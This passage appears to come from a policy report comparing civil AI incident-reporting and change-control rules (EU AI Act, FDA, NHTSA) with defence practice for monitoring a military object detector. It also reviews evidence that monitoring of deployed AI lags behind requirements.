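Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so nobody can judge how well this reporting works.

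The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on future changes with it in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a maker of software that finds tumours could plan to add images from new scanners, provided each version passes a stated test.

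This would suit the detector well. The army could approve retraining within the existing domain in advance, provided each version passes a fixed set of tests and the unit can roll it back. The tests should compare each version with the one originally approved rather than the previous one. If each update may lower sensitivity by two percentage points, five updates can take it from 90 to 80 percent without breaking the rule.

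Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The requirement applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies must still report a crash when the system handed over control at the last second. The main weakness is that the reports don't include miles driven, so a large fleet with a low crash rate can look worse than a small fleet with a high one.

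| Civil rule | Nearest equivalent in defence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring throughout a system's life (EU) | Monitoring duties in the British directive and the American manual |
| Serious-incident reports with deadlines (EU) | Internal reporting, with no comparable public deadline for AI |
| Changes agreed in advance (FDA) | Proposed by CSIS for Britain |
| Crash reports for automated vehicles (NHTSA) | General accident reporting |

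Armed forces can't publish every failure, because an enemy would read the reports. They could still send the reports, with the number of missions flown, to an independent office inside the ministry, which could calculate failure rates and warn other units.

### How well monitoring is done

The best recent evidence suggests that monitoring practice lags well behind the requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops held by NIST in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants lacked trusted standards for monitoring, agreed baselines and thresholds for action. The correct answers needed to check a system's outputs were often late, expensive or missing, and logs were scattered across systems. Some participants didn't know what their organisation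 planned to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

Rao and colleagues recorded opinions and didn't measure how quickly anyone finds faults. People who attend a workshop on monitoring may also be more aware of its problems than most, or work in organisations that monitor better. The study concentrates on generative AI, which the American test manual excludes, so the military has the least guidance on the systems with which the civil experts report many difficulties.

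In Britain, CSIS finds that the monitoring requirements of JSP 936 don't translate into concrete contractual terms, and that no defined route connects results from the AI Model Arena to monitoring in service. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, the Defence AI Centre's handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle that includes monitoring. But in *Laying the Groundwork*, the UK Ministry of Defence says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage" and that a shortage of qualified people is the most significant challenge.

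The ministry's report contains no figures on how many systems are monitored or how often monitoring has led to a retest. It presents one arrangement as a model, in which officers within units report AI incidents and pass on new guidance, much as safety officers do for accidents. These officers will hear about a misidentified ambulance if an analyst catches the error in time, but not about a convoy that nobody saw, so they also need time and drones to check places where the detector found nothing.
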